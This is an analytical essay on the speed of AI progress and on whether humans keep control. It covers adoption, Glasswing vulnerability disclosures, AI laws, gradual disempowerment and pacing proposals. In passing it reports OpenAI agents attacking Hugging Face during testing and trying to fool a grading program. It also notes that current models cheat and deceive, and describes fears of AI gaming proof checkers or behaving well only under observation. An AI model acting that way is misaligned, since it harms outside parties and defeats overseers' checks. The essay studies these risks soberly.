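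If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, would have had less than an hour to talk the captain out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if they'd had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

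The danger comes from what MacAskill and Moorhouse call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people still need the same time to think, learn and persuade one another, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another way to picture the asymmetry, in which the past century's technology arrives on the usual dates but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

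Their example of a fixed schedule is the approval of the first Covid vaccine in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' public notice before such meetings. More scientific talent would not have shortened that notice period. Anthropic similarly observes that more intelligence cannot bring forward an election if a constitution fixes its date.

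The thought experiment shows why speed would be a problem better than it shows how large the problem would be. Faster invention doesn't obviously make each crisis shorter. The length of the missile crisis depended on how quickly ships crossed the Atlantic and governments exchanged messages, and ten times as many physicists would not have changed that. In a more realistic version, crises would last about as long as usual, but there would be more of them, and they would involve weapons that nobody had yet learned to handle.

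Slow processes also hold back some technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development or particle physics, which need slow or expensive experiments. So a danger that appears in software leaves much less time for a response than one that requires factories or clinical trials. They think a century of technological progress in under ten years is likely, but that forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is still uncertain.

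They don't claim that the faster decade would be worse overall. They expect AI advisers to help people decide, but good decisions would still be limited by how fast people can think and when institutions are scheduled to act. That makes preparation more valuable, because rules and procedures that exist before the acceleration begins don't have to be invented during it.

### Whether adoption sets the pace

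Narayanan and Kapoor think this way of measuring the race starts counting at the wrong moment. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products happen at different speeds. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but changing how hospitals or courts work takes years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

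Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, not when a company develops it. If so, T in the comparison includes the time a technology takes to spread, and a doubling every 3.6 months in the laboratory does not shorten that time much. They conclude that people should worry less about how fast capabilities develop and concentrate on how they are used.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence that adoption can be slow. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but Narayanan pointed out in a World Bank presentation that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also surveyed about 50 kinds of software for predicting people's behaviour, used in areas such as criminal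 justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

Barriers to adoption can also disappear quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of reasoning models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, which removed a barrier that had lasted for most of a year. Learning how to reorganise a hospital is much harder than changing a product, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the opposing view that advanced AI might solve its own deployment problems by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job.

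AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the team behind *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones determine the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a prediction tool for sepsis, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up one percentage point from the year before. Both figures are old. At most, they show that individuals can adopt AI well before their institutions do, and that surveys about "using AI" measure very different things.

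The more important objection is that some dangers hardly depend on adoption. Unfair decisions by hospital software or sudden unemployment can only happen after many organisations have started using AI, but a cyberattack needs only one competent attacker. An intelligence explosion needs only the AI companies, which are lightly regulated and use their own models as soon as they can. In the scenario that the AI Futures Project considers likely, the users who matter most are those companies, the government and the military. We can't infer how much they use AI from the average office worker's half an hour a week.

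The attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for the claim that risks arise only when AI is deployed. OpenAI was only testing the agents, and the damage happened to a different company. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving agents a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented most of the trouble. That reply is reasonable, and it fits their view that the limits on AI should come from outside the AI system. But if a private test counts as deployment, their argument no longer offers the reassurance of a slow period of adoption in which people can notice a problem and deal with it.

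Slow adoption can even make things worse, because people have to adopt defences too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. This makes it unlikely that a badly tested AI will soon be directing aeroplanes. But an organisation that takes decades to install a new system may also take a long time to install protection against a new kind of attack, which leaves it exposed for longer to attackers who adopt AI faster.

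Narayanan and Kapoor call for resilience, meaning that institutions need to be able to react quickly to effects nobody predicted. They admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing comes close to a real test of response time. From April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had an equally good model. In the first weeks, these partners together found ten thousand serious flaws, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

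Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, so a maintainer fixing a hundred of them one at a time would need almost four years. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

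Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since most of the reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public. Its public records don't show patches arriving on the scale it hoped for. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that, as of 22 May, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all kinds and knew of 97 patches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes on 2 November. In the preceding eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings to its total but only 15 fixes.

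The total had reached 37,966 by then, but most of these findings are candidates that nobody has checked, so they can't all be counted as known flaws that people left open. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. According to VulnCheck, 34 reports had been published about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The curl project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. AI had sped up the search for possible flaws, but people then had to spend time finding out which were real.

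The count of fixes is also too low. VulnCheck has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the company's ledger lists as fixed. About 1,600 other findings were duplicates, and someone else may have found and fixed some of those flaws first. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it would omit a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly patched in its own product.

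Companies that fix their own code have been much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. Users of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes this largely to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. So the delay depends on more than how fast people can work. Much of it comes from having too few people responsible for widely used software, and more funding could shorten it.

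There is less evidence about how the partners are doing overall. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, a figure based on a survey of some of the partners. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found something "fishy" about the company's earlier data and called its refusal to release details a big problem. AI can also help write patches, but The Hacker News cites research showing that these can introduce new security risks, so somebody has to check them too.

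Whether AI has outpaced the response depends on what one compares. In open-source software, finding flaws has clearly outpaced fixing them. But as far as VulnCheck could tell, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced. That gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because a large jump in capability did not immediately cause much damage. However, this was because Anthropic had kept the model from the public, not because attackers are slow to adopt new tools. Anthropic warned in May that many companies would soon have equally capable models. For defenders, T was the time until attackers had one too. The share of catalogued flaws that attackers have exploited is also weak evidence about the flaws still in the queue.

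### Slow laws and a fast order

Legislation moved much more slowly than the software companies in 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million.

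Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028. Even after the legislature passed the law, the audits were still about 18 months away, or five doublings at METR's latest pace.

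These laws mostly require companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong, which makes sense for models that don't exist yet. The delay would matter more if the laws listed particular dangerous abilities, because the list would soon be out of date. The laws mainly affect how soon problems are noticed. A 72-hour reporting deadline could save weeks, but only if the company understands what it has seen, which OpenAI's leaders did not in early July. The government must still decide what to do after it receives a report.

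In June, the same month that Amodei compared lawmakers to Treebeard, the federal government showed that it can decide much faster. The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June. The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July, after about a sixth of the time the horizon takes to double.

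No legislature could have passed a new law that quickly. The department could act because it already had the power to control exports, which it had been given years earlier for other reasons. This is strong evidence that governments aren't always too slow to affect AI, but weaker evidence that they can respond well. An executive order that month also set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, officials were still refusing to explain how the system worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can hardly judge whether the government is identifying the right dangers.

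An order to withdraw an AI model works while the model runs on its developer's own computers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. It also would not patch any flaws the model had found.

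## Whether humans remain participants or become bystanders

A participant has effective control over an outcome, meaning that their choices change it and they understand enough to choose well. A bystander lacks that control, even if they follow events closely or hold an official position. Many people are somewhere in between, and the same person can be a participant in one decision and a bystander to another. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two of its models in June, the order clearly changed what happened, but it is harder to tell whether officials understood the models well enough to decide wisely.

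Effective control is different from doing the work. An assembly-line worker helps build cars without deciding which cars the factory makes, while an architect lays no bricks but largely decides what the building will look like. AI could therefore do nearly all of the world's work without turning people into bystanders. Formal authority is not enough for control. British monarchs can in theory refuse to approve a law, but none has since 1708. Benefiting from a decision isn't enough either, since a child can live comfortably on choices the parents make.

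### A manager, an owner and a patient

Suppose a manager approves every proposal from an AI system without reading any of them. The manager has authority but no effective control, because automatic approval would produce the same result. The manager could start reading the proposals, but if the system makes 200 a day and each takes 20 minutes to read, reading them all would take about 67 hours a day.

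Reading a sample would help with some mistakes. If the manager reads a random 5 percent of the proposals and recognises every bad one among them, the chance of catching at least one of n bad proposals is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance that the sample includes at least one bad proposal is 90 percent when there are 45 of them, but 5 percent when there is only one. Sampling therefore gives the manager control over frequent mistakes but hardly any over a single disastrous one.

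A different problem arises when an owner can change the outcome by halting a system but cannot judge when to do so. Suppose the system is dangerous on one day in a hundred, and a warning light comes on during 90 percent of the dangerous days and 10 percent of the safe ones. Only about one warning in 12 would be real. An owner who halts the system at every warning would do so about every nine days, nearly always unnecessarily, and may well start to ignore the warnings. OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position in early July, when they cut off communication between their agents without understanding it.

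A patient usually knows far less about medicine than the doctor, but is still a participant in the treatment. The patient knows whether a longer life would be worth the side effects, and can refuse the treatment or ask another doctor. So people can choose well without understanding as much as the expert. But the patient depends on other people who know as much as the doctor, such as colleagues who would notice bad practice. If two doctors each miss one diagnosis in ten and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same diagnosis only one time in a hundred. A second opinion from an exact copy of the first doctor would add nothing. People who rely on AI have the patient's kind of control only if they can check its advice in a way that doesn't repeat its mistakes.

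### Who did what in two results of November 2026

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he discovered the proof "working with Claude". According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

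Anthropic reported in August that, in an earlier attempt, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result by accident. People had chosen the original problem, but not the one Claude solved. Claude wrote up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them, and Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, examined the work.

On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as a set of towns that need electricity cables. The algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had tried for decades to find an algorithm with both properties. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist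 Scott Aaronson quotes the three as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

| Task | Riemann hypothesis | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Famous since 1859 | Well known for decades |
| Guiding the search | Alpöge, until near the end | Very little human guidance |
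| Finding the main ideas | Alpöge and Claude, in unknown proportions | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Checking | Computer programs, and people who read the theorem | Khanna, Putterman and Song |
| Explaining | Mostly still to be done in November | Khanna, Putterman and Song |

Khanna, Putterman and Song acted more like magazine editors than traditional authors. An editor controls what the magazine prints, but not whether anyone writes something worth printing. Alpöge had more influence over the search itself, at least for most of it. In both cases the problem was already famous, so choosing it took little judgment. Deciding which new questions are worth asking is harder, and Anthropic's tests of research judgment suggest that earlier in the year people were still better than AI at making at least some of these decisions.

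### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians declared Alpöge's proof correct the day after its release, although it has 17 million lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 24 years to finish it.

They could do so because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But as Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, a program can confirm only that the proof establishes the stated theorem, not that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. A person has to check that by reading the statement. The statement, some related theorems and the list of basic assumptions together take up about twenty lines.

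The hypothesis says that wherever the zeta function equals zero, apart from the known cases of −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of the input is one half. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. The first formal statement of the hypothesis did not exclude 1. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the arbitrary value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. The value was not zero, so the slip was harmless. Excluding too many cases would be more dangerous, because the statement might then be easy to prove, and every checking program would accept the proof.

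The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the remaining checks. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. One checker took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

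Several checkers are much safer than one only if they don't share a flaw. If three checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bad proof, and their errors were independent, all three would accept it one time in a billion. But a flaw in Lean's logic could lead all three to accept the same bad proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes building a checker to deal with this problem. The checker comes with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false theorem, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

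Such checkers became more urgent in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and some people feared a model might exploit a bug in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. But the fear is reasonable, because OpenAI's agents tried hard to fool a grading program in July.

Claude also helped with the checking, because Sutherland used Claude Code to run the tests. This would be a poor safeguard if everyone had to trust Claude's report of the results, but other people can run the same programs, and many did.

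None of this helps anyone understand why the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had a milder version of this problem before AI wrote any proofs. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, had finished a proof so complicated that he wasn't certain it was right, and had asked Buzzard whether it could be put into Lean. Scholze had at least found the ideas himself. Alpöge's proof came without a written paper, and the Lean and Mathlib communities are looking to mathematicians to explain its new ideas. Explaining them may become easier, because on 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a version with about 76,000 lines, which our reader could finish in a little over five weeks.

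Few decisions outside mathematics come with a short statement that people can read and a program that can check the rest. If an AI system proposed a reform of a country's hospitals, people could read the goals, but no program could prove that patients would be better off. Mathematicians also lost nothing by waiting a day for the checks, whereas a company whose rivals are already acting on AI advice may not want to wait.

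### The case that people stay in charge

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar division of labour to spread through the economy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that people will spend more and more of their working time controlling AI, which includes specifying its tasks and supervising its work. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is far more advanced than today's, and they argue that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

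The two mathematical results give this view some support. AI did much or most of the inventive work, but people still decided what counted as a solution and whether to accept it. Specifying goals could remain important however capable AI becomes, because goals depend on what people want. An AI system might know more than any mayor about building hospitals and schools, but the town's residents would still have to decide which they needed more.

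Some steps also require people by definition. A patient's consent to an operation counts because the patient gives it, and an election needs voters. AI can advise these people, but if it consented or voted for them, the result would no longer be the patient's consent or an election. These steps and the adoption of new technology both take time, which gives people opportunities to change course.

However, requiring a human step guarantees humans only formal authority. If legislators passed a thousand-page bill that AI had drafted and nobody had read, they would be in the same position as the manager who approves everything. They could also abolish a required human step when its slowness became inconvenient.

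The amount of work to supervise is another problem. If an engineer at Anthropic could carefully read a day's code in half an hour in 2024, the 45-fold increase since then would raise that to 22.5 hours. AI could do most of the reviewing while people supervise it. This can work if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code, but two models with similar training may well miss the same errors.

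Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim, saying they don't know what will come after the stage they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. Their essay gives reason to expect that people can control very capable AI, but much less reason to expect that people could control a superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to imagine.

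### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to take it. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also serve people because they depend on human work, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society that could do without it.

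Coffee is one of the paper's examples. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mainly to earn a living, and their customers can pay because they have jobs too. The system works without anyone caring much about coffee drinkers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI did the work instead, workers would lose most of that income and have less to spend, and their strikes would no longer cause disruption.

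Governments could change in the same way. A state that raises most of its money by taxing workers has a practical reason to keep them productive and reasonably content, but it has less reason to listen to its citizens if the money comes from taxing AI companies instead. Even history's cruellest governments needed people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limited how badly they could treat their citizens before the system collapsed.

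People might try to use politics to protect their position in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing workers could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting laws could make them richer still. Because the economy, culture and the state affect one another, people losing influence in one would find it harder to keep it in the others.

Competition could also remove human oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that supervise AI strictly to lose business to companies that don't. Suppose, for example, that a human check costs $50 per decision and prevents a $100,000 mistake once in every thousand decisions. It saves an average of $100 per decision, so it pays for itself. If better AI makes these mistakes ten times rarer, the check saves only $10, and a company that keeps it is $40 per decision worse off than a rival that drops it.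 More reliable AI therefore weakens the business case for supervision, even if the remaining mistakes do great harm to people outside the company.

The law could restore that case. If the company had to pay $1 million for each mistake, the check would again save $100 per decision. So oversight could survive competition, but preserving it may require rules that companies have a growing incentive to oppose.

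People could stay rich but lose their influence over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Suppose people start out receiving all of the economy's income, and their income then grows by 3 percent a year while the whole economy grows by 30 percent. After 20 years, they are about 80 percent richer but receive less than 1 percent of the total, so their spending has little effect on what the economy produces. If they could never regain their influence, this would be a catastrophe even if nobody died, because they would have permanently lost control over the future.

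This argument assumes far less about AI than the argument about a hostile superintelligence. People could lose their influence even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted, because the owners might simply want cheaper labour. Aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent this, and neither would slower progress, unless people used the extra time to protect their influence.

### Whether people would let it happen

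Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. Real societies also push back, for example through political movements and open conflict, and Jedlička finds it implausible that people would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

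Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect people to become less able to resist as AI replaces them. A strike, for example, works only while the employer needs the strikers. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people will become alarmed enough to act before they lose the power to do so. A slow decline in influence gives them more time, but also makes the danger easier to ignore, especially while incomes are rising.

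Jedlička points out that people act on the harms they expect before those harms occur, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Workers who expect AI to replace them could likewise organise while their employers still depend on them. This makes gradual disempowerment less likely to proceed unopposed, but it doesn't make a good outcome likely. Jedlička thinks the conflict caused by the expected arrival of powerful AI could itself be among the most serious disruptions.

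It also matters which people keep control. If the shareholders of a few AI companies continued to direct those companies, humans would still be running the economy, but nearly everyone else would be a bystander. Even the shareholders might soon become bystanders if their companies grew too complicated for them to judge, because they could still intervene but couldn't tell when they should.

### Aligned but beyond understanding

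OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. Its central claim is that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

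Even with a perfectly aligned system, people might not understand enough to choose well. The system should help them stay in control if they want to, and should stop when they tell it to, so their choices would still change the outcome. But suppose it recommended a new kind of power station for reasons that would take a human expert 50 years to follow. People could refuse, but they would have no better grounds for refusing than for agreeing. After a long run of good advice, they would probably stop asking for reasons and approve whatever it proposed. They would also have trouble confirming that the system was still aligned.

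A gap in understanding does not always have this effect. Nobody needed to follow the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof to know that the theorem was true, because checking the proof was much easier than finding it. People could keep a good deal of control over a superintelligence if most of its important work were also much easier to check than to do. They would have much less if its most important advice was about matters like war or economic policy, where the only test might be to follow it and see what happened.

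OpenAI proposes limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably keep track of what a model is doing. This is a sensible start, since nobody can correct behaviour they haven't noticed. But keeping track of a system is easier than judging its decisions, just as anyone can watch the chess engine Stockfish play without knowing whether a particular move is good.

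Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair description of the proposal so far, because a limit with no number and no enforcement cannot stop anyone, but it is too dismissive of the principle.

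OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it a poor guide to what a model will be able to do. Faisal reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from reasoning models. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests.

Some people who share OpenAI's aim doubt that anyone could achieve it after building a superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, praises the post and opposes handing the future over to AI. But he expects very strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists, because every known alternative would then look worse in some way. He concludes that if nobody can find a good plan for even an aligned superintelligence, it makes little sense to keep trying to build one.

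Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, jokes that it would be nice if there were someone who could do something about Altman's worries. Altman is a participant in what OpenAI builds, but he has less control over whether anyone builds a superintelligence, since a rival could carry on if OpenAI stopped. OpenAI gives the same reason for wanting shared rules, saying that more cautious companies would otherwise fall behind.

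## Whether the pace of AI progress can be slowed

Companies determine the speed of AI progress when they decide how many chips to buy, how many researchers to hire and how soon to use each new model to build the next one. In the argument from fast progress, this speed is a fact that people can only react to. But because it depends on companies' decisions, METR's trend line is a forecast of when AI will reach some ability if companies carry on as they have. The AI Futures Project says openly that it expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 only if nobody deliberately slows down.

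A modest slowdown could make a large difference. If the time horizon went back to doubling every seven months, which seemed fast at the time, people would have 20 more months before it reached a working year.

Companies can hold models back. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In early September it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These delays were short, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Holding back a release also doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can keep using the unreleased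 model to build its successor.

### Amodei's proposals

In September, Amodei called for "pacing", or limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were the speed-up in AI research since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. Pacing would not mean halting training, and he expects progress "will still seem fast".

People who proposed a slowdown used to be asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks this was a good question in 2023, when models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively. Studying alignment on those models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how training produces this behaviour and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

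This answer is convincing for systems like today's, but less so for a superintelligence, which MIRI expects to behave well in tests until it no longer has to. The slowdown also has to give safety research enough time to finish. If that research needs two years and dangerous capabilities are one year away, companies would have to cut the speed of capabilities research by more than half.

Amodei's plan in September had three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes them as having desks, badges, company laptops, and access to both the training process and finished models. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial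 control, but the company can still redact material for security, legal or commercial reasons. The evaluators can say publicly when a redaction mattered. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's autumn review, which shows how much this exception can cover.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Karpf argues that evaluators will depend on the AI industry if it pays them well, and will soon apply for jobs at the companies they evaluate if it doesn't. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. The worry about jobs is realistic, since one member of METR's small team had turned down an offer from Anthropic. But it is mainly an argument for making evaluators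 compulsory and independent, and Amodei also wants governments to require them. Karpf objects more fundamentally to letting the head of a leading AI company design the rules at all.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
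3. Every frontier company gives evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Models that reach certain capability thresholds may go ahead only if safety and security have improved to match.

The government could block internal training as well as public releases. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes two further conditions in the outline: states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause.

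Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff into security and monitoring, and that it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

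The newspaper sees the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure on Anthropic, which had sold shares to the public earlier in November. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors did not obviously react badly to the delay. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a six-month delay.

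### How much time the waits would buy

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait per generation of Claude would add up to 84 days if six more generations separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from an AI that Anthropic can no longer stop. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 360 and 540 days.

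Häggström intends these sums to be generous, because they assume that all progress stops during each wait. In fact researchers would go on working with the previous model. If a new model makes research g times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of w days delays progress by only

w × (1 − 1/g)

This assumes that the wait is shorter than the time between new models. If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days.

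| Wait for each model | Six waits added together | Delay if g = 1.5 | Delay if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 28 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 180 days | 270 days |

More detailed modelling gives similar results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and attributes the small effect to researchers carrying on with a model only slightly behind. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But a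 forecasting model would have to be very different to show these waits adding the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

The waits would matter more if progress became very fast. If a better model appeared every month, a 60-day wait would keep researchers two models behind the best one. In the growth model of the feedback loop, a wait of w days makes AI research labour depend on what A, the level of AI software, was w days earlier:

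growth rate of A = k × A(w days ago)^λ × A(now)^(−β)

With a waiting period of w days, software cannot become infinitely good by a definite date, whatever the values of λ and β. All the models that do research during a given w-day period already exist when it begins, and they can do only a finite amount of work. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. The comparison is fair, although growth could still be far too fast for people to follow.

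Anthropic's version has another advantage that the number of days doesn't measure. It bars the new model only from capabilities research, so safety researchers can use the model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. This would speed up safety research relative to capabilities research. But the boundary between the two is blurry. For example, a better way to detect cheating makes a model safer and also makes training more effective.

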